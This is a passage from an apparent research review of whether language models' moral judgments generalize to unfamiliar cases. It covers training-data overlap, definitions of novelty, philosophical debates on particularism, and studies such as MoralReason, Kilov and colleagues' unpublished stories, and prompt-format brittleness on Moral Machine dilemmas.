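Nobody knows whether a few hundred matches in billions of documents would affect a verdict. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a much higher rate by putting four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems into 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on those problems was 13 to 17 points higher in three models than after training without duplicates. Each problem's rate of four in 10,000 is 13 times the upper bound on the match rate when a sample of 100,000 documents contains no matches.

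### From open models to closed ones

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to extend an overlap argument to models with secret training data. They asked models that accept images whether a photograph contains a given kind of object. They counted a photograph and an object as an out-of-distribution pair if the object was incidental to the scene or appeared in an unusual form, because they expected training to teach models little about such objects.

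Many of their test photographs come from the validation part of COCO, a standard image collection. Models train on a separate part of COCO, so a search for the test photographs would have found nothing, whatever the models had learned. Lin and colleagues therefore applied their selection rules to COCO's training photographs and, for 50 open models, checked what share of the selected photographs had any training text that mentioned the object. The 95% upper bound on this share was at most 5% for 49 models and at most 2% for 27. The training pairs and the test pairs were nearly indistinguishable in a statistical test, so they applied the result to the test pairs.

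This method uses real training text, but it counts only text attached to the same photograph. A model could learn about half-hidden dogs from thousands of other photographs whose captions mention them, and none of those captions would count as overlap. Lin and colleagues estimate that at least 89% of comparable open models would have an overlap under 5%. That estimate treats the 50 models as independent draws, but at least 19 of them belong to one family, InternVL.

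Lin and colleagues could not check the training text of the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini, so they compared drops in performance instead. Both models did worse on the out-of-distribution pairs than on ordinary pairs, and the drops were similar to the average drop in two open InternVL models. Drops counted as similar if they were within 7.0 points of each other, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell 4.7 to 6.1 points more than the InternVL average. Lin and colleagues conclude that the closed models treat the pairs as out-of-distribution too.

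This conclusion doesn't follow, because small, hidden or oddly shaped objects are hard to recognize, and even a model trained on many such photographs would probably do worse on them. A comparison with equally difficult photographs known to be in the training data could separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, but Lin and colleagues have no such comparison for the closed models. Researchers who reasoned this way about moral cases would take a closed model's bad verdict on the insemination case as evidence that its training data lacked the case, which is the mistake the second requirement is meant to prevent.

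### Cases written later or kept private

If researchers can't search a model's training text, they can use cases written after its data cut-off, the date at which its training data end. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* does this with 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Using posts from these months reduces overlap with publicly documented training data. But a model with a later cut-off may have trained on these posts, and even one with an earlier cut-off has probably trained on many similar ones.

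*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses posts from the same forum but tries to disguise them. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each dilemma without the forum's jargon and format. They asked it three times whether each retelling came from the forum and kept only the 7.2% that it never attributed to the forum. This makes the source harder to recognize, but the retellings keep the key elements of each story, so a search by meaning could still find the originals. A model can also have trained on a post without being able to identify its source.

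Researchers can also write new cases and keep them private, but this works only until they publish them. *Nature* published a discussion of the insemination case in February 2026, and press reports and a Stanford lecture have since repeated the case. Training data that end in 2025 may contain very little like it, while data from late 2026 may include the case itself and an explanation of the mistake it is meant to expose. A claim that a case is new should therefore name the model and the date its training data end.

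Even a case that first appeared after a model's cut-off date may be in its training data. The cut-off date usually describes the web pages in a training set, but a developer can also add synthetic data, which is text written by language models. A newer model that trained on the case may have written some of that text. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now deliberately produce reworded copies of texts in large numbers, so closed training sets probably contain more semantic duplicates than the open ones the study searched.

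Preference data causes a similar problem, because an employee who read about the insemination case could add it to the data the next day. OLMo 2's post-training sets, which include its preference data, make up only 1.7 million of its 3.2 billion documents. But developers use preference data near the end of training, when models may memorize the most.

### Missing words and familiar structures

Even a complete search of an open corpus finds only what the researcher counts as a match. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate 400 test items from templates. The templates fix each dilemma's causal structure, such as whether a harm is a necessary means to a good outcome or a side effect, and whether it would have happened anyway. An exact search would probably find none of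 the 400 items in older training data. But philosophers have written about harm as a means and harm as a side effect for decades, so the structure of the dilemmas is probably common there.

A search by meaning can also wrongly label a new case as familiar. If a training set included Moore and Gottlieb's story of the father who insists on secret intercourse but nothing like the clinic version, the search might still label the clinic version as familiar.

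Spiesberger and colleagues avoid both errors, at least in principle, by defining duplicates by what a model could learn from them. A training story would be a duplicate of a moral test case if learning to judge the story were enough to judge the case. A researcher can check whether the same algorithm solves two programming problems, but with moral cases someone has to decide which differences matter. As with similarity ratings, a person who considers the insemination case a form of incest would count ordinary incest stories as duplicates of it, so whether the case is new would depend on the answer to the moral question that the test asks. Researchers can reduce this dependence by agreeing in advance on a list of moral features and checking which combinations occur in the training text.

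## Is a new combination of familiar moral features a new case?

Suppose researchers agree on a list of moral features, such as whether the people involved consented and how closely they are related, and describe every case by its values for those features. They can then say in what respect a case is new.

A case has a held-out value when the training text covers a feature but omits one of its values. The text might include sperm donors who are strangers, friends or brothers of the husband, but never his father. In a held-out combination, each value occurs in training but the combination doesn't. A case can also depend on a feature that never varied in training. If the training text had no science fiction, death would be permanent in every story, and nothing in the text would bear on the killing of someone whom doctors can restore from yesterday's backup.

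The classification of the insemination case depends on which features are listed. If one of them is the donor's relation to the husband, "father" may be a held-out value. If the list includes only whether the donor belongs to the family and whether he is a blood relative of the wife, a father-in-law has the same values as a brother-in-law, and the case may not be new.

### When the parts don't settle the answer

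A man doesn't help his friend move house on Saturday. In some versions he had promised to help, and in some he spends the day taking an injured neighbor to the hospital. The table gives invented ratings of how acceptable his absence is, from 0 to 100.

| | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 90 | 90 |
| Promise broken | 30 | held out |

The simplest way to predict the missing rating is to add the effects. The broken promise lowers the rating by 60 and the emergency alone changes nothing, so the prediction is 90 − 60 + 0 = 30. But people might say 85, because a medical emergency is a good reason to break a promise to carry boxes. Statisticians call the difference of 55 an interaction, and they write it as an extra term:

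rating = 90 − 60P + 0E + 55PE

P is 1 if the man broke a promise and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if there was an emergency and 0 otherwise. The product PE is zero in all three known cases, so the formula fits them equally well with any number in place of 55. A model trained on only these three cases would have no evidence about the fourth, even though its training data included both a broken promise and an emergency.

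Stretching or squeezing the rating scale doesn't fix this either, because the emergency has no effect of its own on any scale. Looking up the nearest known case gives two answers, because the new case differs by one feature from both a case rated 30 and a case rated 90. The new case also lies outside the convex hull of the other three, as every unseen combination of yes-or-no features does.

People can still answer, because they have seen emergencies excuse other things, such as missing a shift or parking illegally. A language model may have learned this from its training text. If so, it could give about 85 without having read about a broken promise and an emergency together. A right answer in this case would be better evidence of generalization than a right answer about a promise broken on a rainy day, which only requires adding the effects.

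If a case counted as new whenever its full combination of features was missing from the training data, most detailed dilemmas might count as new, because 20 yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations and 30 allow more than a billion. The definition would then fail the first requirement almost as badly as exact wording does. Researchers can avoid this by counting small combinations, such as the promise and the emergency together. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four possible settings, which makes 760 combinations to look for in the training text.

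A model can also score well without learning how features combine. AI Safety Fundamentals (2024) describes a classifier of moral situations that was 99.8% accurate on ordinary test cases. When researchers edited as few as three to five words in a way that changed the correct label, its accuracy fell to as low as 51%. The classifier had probably learned something simpler than the moral features, though the result doesn't show that the edited cases were new combinations of those features.

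### What materials scientists found when they left elements out

Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran the largest of these leave-one-out experiments in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024). They used crystals, where the correct answers are not in dispute, and set up more than 700 tasks from three databases of simulated materials. In each task they removed every material with a certain property from the training set, such as containing magnesium or having a certain crystal symmetry, and tested models on the removed materials. They focused on formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements.

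Most models did well on most tasks, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as a graph, had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that left out a single element. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. ALIGNN's errors were systematic even there. It overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values.

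To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues distinguished two meanings of out-of-distribution. A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set, which was true of every task by design. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its points lie outside the region the training points occupy in representation space.

To find that region, they used UMAP to reduce each material's vector to a point on a plane. They then placed a small bell-shaped bump on every training point and added up the heights of the bumps at each test point. They counted test points with a total density below 0.001 as outside. The table gives the results for five of the tasks.

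| Materials left out of training | Share of test materials inside the training region |
|---|---|
| containing magnesium | 76% |
| containing oxygen | 13% |
| containing hydrogen | 13% |
| made of five or more elements | 92% |
| containing any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |

Materials within a single task also fell on both sides of the split. Among the oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 for the few inside the region and close to zero for the rest.

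More training data helped only in the easy tasks. For materials with five or more elements, the average error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 materials to a million. The models trained on more data overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds more, which Li and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the chemistry in the training set.

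The method for drawing the region has weaknesses. A flat picture of a high-dimensional space can make outlying points look surrounded, as it did with the corners of Balestriero and colleagues' cube. For the neural networks, the vectors came from the model under test, so collapse could make an unfamiliar material look familiar. The fifth-row result is less exposed to collapse because its vectors were chemical and structural descriptors that researchers had designed in advance. Average error tended to fall as density rose, but density did not match the errors perfectly.

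Something people label new is therefore not necessarily new to a model. Nearly all of the materials with five or more elements lay within the region the training data covered, although earlier researchers had treated success on them as a sign of an emergent ability in large models. Similarly, a slight distortion can move a crystal from one symmetry class to another, so removing a whole class from the training set leaves very similar structures in it. Moral categories may work the same way. Removing every text labeled "surrogacy" from a training set would leave plenty about adoption, wet nurses and paid care.

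Whether an element was new also depended on how the model described it. LLM-Prop, which uses a language model to process written descriptions of crystals, did well on ordinary tests but did worst of the models on most tasks that left out an element. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because it treats each element's name as a separate token, while other models describe atoms by attributes such as their row and column in the periodic table. Magnesium, when held out, is therefore a new value for a model that uses only names but a new combination of familiar values for one that uses attributes.

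Chemists agree on which attributes of an atom to record. There is no such agreement about which features of a moral case to record, and some philosophers doubt that any list of features would be enough.

### Can a finite set of cases teach someone to judge new ones?

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. McDowell does not conclude that moral judgment is arbitrary, because he thinks even arithmetic doesn't work the way people assume when they demand a code. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a pupil learns to add two and continues the series correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both the rule the teacher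 meant and the rule the pupil followed. On McDowell's account, people apply a rule in the same way because they share interests, reactions and a sense of which things are similar.

Jonathan Dancy takes a more radical position, called moral particularism. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) summarizes it as the view that there are no general or universal moral principles, and that acting morally is not a matter of applying principles to cases. Dancy mainly argues that the same feature can be a reason in one case and no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to that person, but it is no reason at all if the borrower finds out that the lender stole the book from a library.

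Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that this makes moral learning a mystery. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People learn to use words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply these words to cases they have never met, and they agree often enough to understand one another.
3. They could not do this unless the right acts had something in common that learners pick up.
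4. Acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way too, so what the right acts have in common must be a pattern in ordinary features such as harm or consent.

If there is such a pattern, a sufficiently long principle could describe it, and particularism in its strict form is false.

A particularist can reject the fourth step. The right acts might look like an arbitrary list when described in ordinary terms, and only someone who shares the moral outlook could recognize what unites them. Funny remarks may be like this, since people learn to recognize them without being able to say what they have in common, apart from being funny. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, reports a different reply from Dancy, who suggested that artificial neural networks might learn from cases and classify new ones without using any general principles.

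This reply concedes part of the objection, because once training ends, a network's verdict is a fixed function of its input. Its verdicts therefore follow a pattern, even if writing that pattern down takes thousands or billions of numbers. The remaining dispute is whether a pattern that nobody can state or use counts as a principle. Particularists can accept patterns of this kind and still deny that moral reasoning applies rules. But a version of particularism that denied any pattern would also leave a network nothing to learn. Similarly, according to an abstract for a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, the more radical versions would defeat machine ethics based on neural networks as well as on explicit rules.

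### Jack, Jill and the neural network

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built networks to explore Dancy's suggestion. In Guarini (2006), *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, he concluded that a network might classify nontrivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more problematic. According to Wallach (2007), *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained the network on 22 short cases, such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved", which he labeled permissible, and then tested it on 38 more. The network was relatively good at sorting the new cases. It could learn a bias for or against one sex if Jack and Jill did not perform matching acts in the training cases, and it could not give reasons for its verdicts.

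A later version had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. In each, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive, a consequence or both. The network read each case one phrase at a time, building a vector of 24 numbers from which it computed a verdict. Guarini chose the verdicts that counted as correct, so the test measured whether the network extended his verdicts to new cases, not whether those verdicts were right.

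Guarini then tested how individual features affected the network's output. Every training case had included a motive or a consequence, but the network classified "Jill kills Jack", which had neither, as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a vector the network had never seen and added that Jill gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible. When he combined the killing with the freedom, it classified the case as impermissible. He concludes that killing counted against an act, freedom from a burden counted in its favor, and killing weighed more.

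This is weak evidence about held-out combinations, because four of the training cases already combined killing with freedom from a burden. The network classified all 33 test cases with that pair as impermissible, but extending a known pair to new surroundings is a smaller achievement than judging a pair absent from training. Adding up the effects, with no interaction between them, would also produce all three verdicts.

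The network's internal distances did not always match its verdicts. In one case, which stands for abortion after rape, Jill kills Jack to escape a burden that would keep her in bed for nine months. The network had learned to call this impermissible, but by Mahalanobis distance the case's vector lay closer to the permissible cases. Guarini connects this to Judith Thomson's violinist argument, in which someone wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if disconnected in the next nine months. Some people who oppose abortion after rape think that disconnecting the violinist is permissible, and change their minds when they notice how similar the cases are. Guarini suggests that they may have sensed the similarity before they could state it. Internal distance can therefore mislead as a measure of novelty. A model can represent a story as similar to cases with one verdict and still give the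 opposite verdict, because later layers weigh the features again.

Guarini takes a position between Dancy and the defenders of strict rules. He prefers contributory standards, under which a feature counts for or against an act but other features can outweigh it. In the weak version he favors, the direction is fixed, but the amount can vary from case to case. Attenuators are features that weaken another feature's effect, and disablers are features that cancel it. In the invented ratings, the emergency is an attenuator because it reduces how much breaking the promise counts against the act from 60 points to 5. The theft in Dancy's book example is a disabler. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini gives a central role to "surveyable" standards, which are short and simple enough for people to reason with. A standard isn't surveyable if its list of disablers grows too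 long for that.

Each of these positions implies something different about the missing rating in the promise example.

| Position | What follows from the three known ratings |
|---|---|
| Every feature has a fixed weight | The missing rating is 30, and the same sum settles every other combination of known features |
| Features have a fixed direction but a variable weight | The missing rating is below 90, but nothing settles how far below |
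| There is a shared pattern, possibly a complicated one | A definite answer exists, but three cases are too few to identify the pattern |
| Strict particularism | Nothing follows, and someone has to judge the new case itself |

On the fixed-weight view, a held-out combination is hardly new, because anyone who knows the weights can work out the answer. On the other views, it can be new in a way that matters, though a learner with experience of many other emergencies may still get it right. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are correct, a model that fails on held-out combinations has learned a pattern that fits its training cases but isn't the one people use. A particularist would not expect any finite test to rule out such failures.

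The human answer may also be unreliable. The psychologist Greene (2017) argues that good moral intuitions require representative data, and that this requirement becomes a serious problem in unusual, often hypothetical cases, such as some trolley dilemmas, in which saving several people means that one person dies. People have seen many promises broken in emergencies, so a panel's average rating of 85 for such a case would be some evidence of the correct answer, but ratings become weaker evidence as the combination of features becomes more unusual.

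### Does a model have to match the mechanism behind the data?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) proposes a much stricter condition for success on new cases. It claims that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if the model computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. This means that the parts of the representation and the ways of combining them correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every possible input. For example, a program that multiplies a number by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, but a chain of short straight lines fitted to the curve x² is not, however closely it follows the curve where there are data.

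A ReLU network's output is always made of straight pieces. If the network learns x² from points between −3 and 3, it extends its last piece in a straight line beyond them. That line has a slope of about 6, so the network would predict about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and the error grows without limit as x increases. If the network instead learns the absolute value of x, which consists of two straight lines, it can extrapolate with essentially no error. Rocha and colleagues infer that failures like the one with x² come from what a network can represent, not from a shortage of data. This fits the hydrogen results, in which a larger training set made the errors worse.

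The second experiment is about distance. The target was sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the center and test points between 2.2 and 4 units away. A sine repeats every 2π, about 6.28, so some distant points have the same answer as points in the training region. A point where x² + y² is 8 has the same answer as one where it is 8 − 6.28 = 1.72, which the training data cover. A point where x² + y² is 6 has no such match, although it is nearer to the training data.

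By this standard, the training data determined the answers for 56.3% of the distant test points. A search over formulas recovered the exact expression and predicted those answers to within rounding error. Six neural networks trained on the same data were badly wrong on these points and agreed with one another far more than their errors justified. The points with determined answers were farther from the training data on average than the others (1.16 units against 0.82), so a detector that flagged distant points would have flagged the answerable ones most strongly.

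The example shows that a case can be far from the training data and still have an answer. It is weaker evidence that the formula search discovered the law from the data. The training points covered only 0.61 of one cycle, so they did not show that the pattern repeats. The search found the repetition because the researchers had included the sine function among its building blocks. When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula, though its error on the training data was large enough to reveal the mistake. Rocha and colleagues accept the general point, and argue that in the existing successes a person supplied the right structure in advance.

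They also say that their criterion is not a theorem. Their analysis of runaway errors covers networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, a step that keeps activations within a limited range. Language models use normalization and output probabilities, so the analysis doesn't apply to them directly. For language models, they rely on earlier studies in which performance fell when researchers altered puzzles or replaced familiar names with invented ones.

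The criterion is also hard to refute. Rocha and colleagues explain that high accuracy on new cases would not count against it, because a model can be accurate without being exact. The only evidence against it would be exact agreement on deliberately chosen difficult inputs, or performance that kept improving with more data or larger models on a mechanism that a network can't represent. ALIGNN's predictions for most of the left-out elements were very good but not exact, and most users would call that generalization. The claim that models can't generalize without the right structure is therefore much weaker than it sounds, since a model without that structure could still be right about nearly every new case.

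In morality, there are at least two candidates for the mechanism that the criterion requires a model to match. One is whatever leads people to make and write down moral judgments. A model that matched it exactly would repeat people's mistakes, including any tendency to treat the insemination case as incest out of disgust. The other is a correct moral theory, if there is one, but nobody could confirm that a model had matched it without first settling which theory is correct.

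Rocha and colleagues recommend systems that find an explicit structure, such as a formula or a logical rule, and then execute it exactly. If morality is uncodifiable, as McDowell argues, any short rule of this kind will eventually give a verdict that thoughtful people reject, and a system that executes the rule exactly will make that error consistently. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a suitable rule exists, but it may be far too long for anyone to find or check.

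The criterion also cannot sort moral cases into new and familiar ones. It depends on how a model computes its answer, and a language model uses components fitted to data to compute every verdict. The criterion would therefore classify the surprise party and the insemination case the same way. But researchers can test a narrower version of the idea without knowing the whole mechanism. A model whose ratings follow the fixed-weight formula should rate a promise broken in an emergency at about 30, while a model that has learned how emergencies affect obligations should rate it near 85.

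## What have tests on unfamiliar moral cases found?

Most researchers who test moral judgment in language models do not study new cases. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 on the moral competence of language models, and all but one tested verdicts. In 52 of the papers (75%), researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as answers from crowd workers or experts. In 66 (96%), they used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have trained on once the set was public. Only 28 (41%) examined whether a model's verdicts stay the same across similar cases or repeated questions.

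A smaller group of researchers has tried to test models on unfamiliar cases. Two of their studies report numbers, and in both the researchers assumed the cases were new.

### Unseen cases from the same dataset

In *MoralReason* (2026, first posted November 2025), An and Du trained a small model to follow one moral theory and tested whether it would apply the theory to cases outside its training set. They call these cases out-of-distribution.

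The study used the 680 "high-ambiguity" dilemmas from MoralChoice, a public collection of short dilemmas with two possible actions each. Human annotators had disagreed on these 680. In one, a soldier has to decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again.

The annotators had not said which action each moral theory recommends, so An and Du prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to reason through each dilemma as a utilitarian (who aims to produce the most good), as a deontologist (who asks which duties apply and which acts are never allowed) and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what the act would show about a person's character). They treated Claude's choice as the theory's answer. A high score for utilitarianism therefore means that the trained model chose what Claude chose when told to reason as a utilitarian. A utilitarian philosopher might choose differently.

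An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories did not all agree, using the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. For each theory, they used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters. The copy gained three points for choosing the theory's action, lost one for choosing the other action, and lost three for an unclear answer. It could also gain up to two extra points for using words associated with the theory. The table gives the scores on the 50 test dilemmas. Each model's scores add up to one.

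| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. Training on virtue ethics never raised the score above its starting value of 0.586. An and Du suspect that further training was ineffective because the base model already leaned toward virtue ethics, though a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

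An and Du call a case out-of-distribution if it is not in the training set. They did not measure how much the test dilemmas differed from the training dilemmas. Both sets came from the same collection, MoralChoice, passed the same filter and got their answers from the same model, Claude, so this was an ordinary held-out test. The test dilemmas may even have been in Qwen3's pretraining data, though probably without Claude's answers, since MoralChoice came out in 2023 and Qwen3 in 2025.

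The size of the gains depends on the scoring formula. An and Du first compute s, the share of a theory's preferred actions that the model chose. They then convert the three shares into scores:

score(f) = exp(s_f / τ) / [exp(s_u / τ) + exp(s_d / τ) + exp(s_v / τ)]

Here u, d and v stand for the utilitarian, deontological and virtue theories, f is any one of them, and τ is a constant. A smaller τ exaggerates the differences between the shares. Because shares lie between 0 and 1, scores as far apart as 0.964 and 0.014 are possible only if τ is below about 0.24. If τ were 0.1, shares of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60 would produce roughly the scores before training, and shares of 0.80, 0.38 and 0.42 roughly those after utilitarian training. The gain of 0.757 could then mean that the model chose the utilitarian action in about 15 more of the 50 dilemmas, a real but less dramatic change.

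An and Du also report the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model peaked at step 75 of 150 and then got worse. A developer without access to the test dilemmas would not have known to stop there.

Always choosing the second action could explain part of the utilitarian result. Across all 680 dilemmas, Claude chose the first action 74.7% of the time as a deontologist and 58.5% of the time as a utilitarian, a gap of about 110 dilemmas. The gap must come from the 171 dilemmas that An and Du kept, because the theories agree on the rest. The utilitarian answer is therefore the second action in at least about 110 of those 171, or 64%. If the two actions always appeared in the same order, a model could match most utilitarian answers by always answering "B". Always answering "A" does not explain the deontological result, because a model that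 did so would have had a much higher virtue score than utilitarian score, and the utilitarian score was higher.

The study is decent evidence that a small model can learn a tendency from 119 dilemmas and show it on other dilemmas from the same collection, but it provides little evidence about cases from elsewhere.

### Unpublished stories

Kilov and colleagues looked for cases that no model could have trained on. They posted the study in 2025 and published a revised version in 2026, and three of them also wrote the survey of 69 papers. They argue that the way standard test cases are written makes the model's task much easier. In an appendix to the preprint, they explain that people who write such cases leave out the clutter of real life, so a reader can assume that every remaining detail matters. The writers also use words such as "steal" and "lie" that make clear what is at stake, and they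 end with a direct question about what to do.

Two experiments tested the same six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model read 12 short stories. For each story, it listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached an overall judgment and said what further information would help. Twenty-two lay people answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best lay answer to each story. Nearly 600 other people then compared answers in pairs and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

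A Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into one number per system, β. Lay answers are fixed at zero, and the chance that a rater prefers a model's answer to the lay one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The stories in the first experiment came from four published sources. One was the Heinz dilemma, a case psychologists have used for decades, in which a man cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five tasks.

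For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues selected 30 of 351 unpublished stories, changed the characters' names and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language. An expert in moral philosophy then chose the best 12. Professional philosophers also answered the questions. For the first task, identifying the morally relevant features, the table converts β into the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the lay answer.

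| Model | Published stories | Unpublished stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Four models beat the lay answers on the published stories, and none did on the unpublished ones. Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the raters' preferences were mild in both experiments. On average, 72% to 73% of raters agreed with the majority on a given comparison. If eight people chose at random, the average majority would be about 64%. The researchers confirmed by simulation that agreement was above chance, but it was not far above.

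On the unpublished stories, Claude and Gemini were worse than lay people at both finding the features and weighting them. But no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or in combining them into an overall judgment, and Gemini was better than lay people at noticing missing information. The study is therefore evidence that some models miss relevant details in untidy stories, but hardly any evidence that their verdicts get worse. The philosophers were no better than the lay people on any task, which may mean that the lay answers were good or that the raters could not recognize expertise.

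Kilov and colleagues assumed that their stories were new because nobody had published them. The wording probably was new, but all the stories were about conflicts between individuals, which are very common on the web, and the researchers did not search for similar ones. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, had also edited the stories, which may have made the text more natural for it than for the other models. However, o1 and Llama 3.3 held up equally well without having edited anything.

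The experiments differed in more than the familiarity of the stories. The unpublished stories had less loaded language, and according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately included irrelevant details. The revised version omits this from its list of strategies, but its abstract still mentions it. The lay answers came from a new group of 22 people, and most raters lived in the United Kingdom instead of North America. Better lay answers in the second experiment would have lowered every model's β by the same amount. Claude's fell by 0.49 and DeepSeek's by 0.31, so better lay answers probably don't explain the whole drop.

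Kilov and colleagues mention both overlap with training data and helpful wording as reasons why models did better on published stories, but their design can't separate the two. They could have separated them by also rewriting the published stories in the untidy style, since a drop in performance on the rewritten versions couldn't be due to new content.

### Performance, competence and adversarial questions

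In the *Nature* paper that introduced the insemination case, Haas and her co-authors argue that tests have to change in a more basic way. According to UAB Reporter, they distinguish moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations. Two models could both approve of lying about a surprise party, one because the party will please the wife and the other because stories about surprise parties usually end happily. They would perform equally well until they were asked about a party that the wife had begged her husband not to hold.

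The researchers argue that competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep giving good answers at scale. They have in mind uses such as deciding how to allocate organs for transplant, where nobody can check each new situation in advance.

Published test questions can't distinguish performance from competence if a model has already learned the answers. The corpus searches described earlier found many test questions in web data but far from all, so UAB Reporter overstates the problem when it says that models have in effect memorized the internet, including the questions that experts devised for humans and the commentary on them. But the concern is sound for famous cases such as the Heinz dilemma. Haas and her co-authors therefore want adversarial questions that models have not seen and that make it hard to guess the answer people want to hear.

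A case can be unseen without being adversarial, or adversarial without being unseen, and the insemination case is supposed to be both. If a model condemns the donation, it may do so because it has seen few such cases or because the story resembles incest. A misleading question can also describe a familiar situation. Someone could describe the surprise party as a husband lying about his Saturdays and secretly calling his wife's best friend. If a model condemned him, the cause would be the misleading description, because surprise parties are common.

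The proposal would also give each question parameters that a researcher can change, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model's answer should change only with the relevant ones. This test doesn't require new questions. It would expose a model that reacts to the wrong features of a familiar case, and it would give some credit to a model that saw the case in training but responds to the right reasons.

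The paper is a roadmap for future tests, so the insemination case illustrates what a good question might look like and is not a finding about how models answer. Joshua May, a co-author, does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He also says that researchers lack tests for this capacity, which limits how confident anyone can be in either view.

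### The same dilemma with different labels

Haas and her co-authors also warn that models are brittle. They cite a case in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether the format was multiple-choice or open-ended. If verdicts change this easily when the moral content stays the same, models may do worse on new cases for reasons unrelated to the cases being new.

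*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, published in April 2025, measured this instability with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The car will kill one of two groups, which differ in number, species, age, gender, fitness and social status. The researchers first repeated an earlier study with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and got nearly identical results. Relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" then reversed almost all of the model's apparent preferences.

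Part of the explanation was that the model favored particular labels whatever the options contained. The rest was a flaw in the earlier study's data. Case 1 was the option that spared more people in about 75% of the choices between groups of different sizes, and the option that spared the pet in about 75% of the choices between a person's life and a pet's. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor sparing larger groups and sparing pets over people.

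The researchers balanced the data and gave four open models 50,000 dilemmas in 16 formats. Some formats swapped the labels or the order of the options. Others changed the punctuation between sections, asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, or told the model never to begin its answer with "I". The table shows how often, on average, a model's answer differed from its answer in the original format.

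| Model | Answers changed, "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Answers changed, "(A)" and "(B)" | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed at random would change its answer half the time. Llama 2 changed its answer at about that rate or higher, because it often stuck to one label in one format and a different label in the next. The researchers conclude that such models cannot reason morally about dilemmas.

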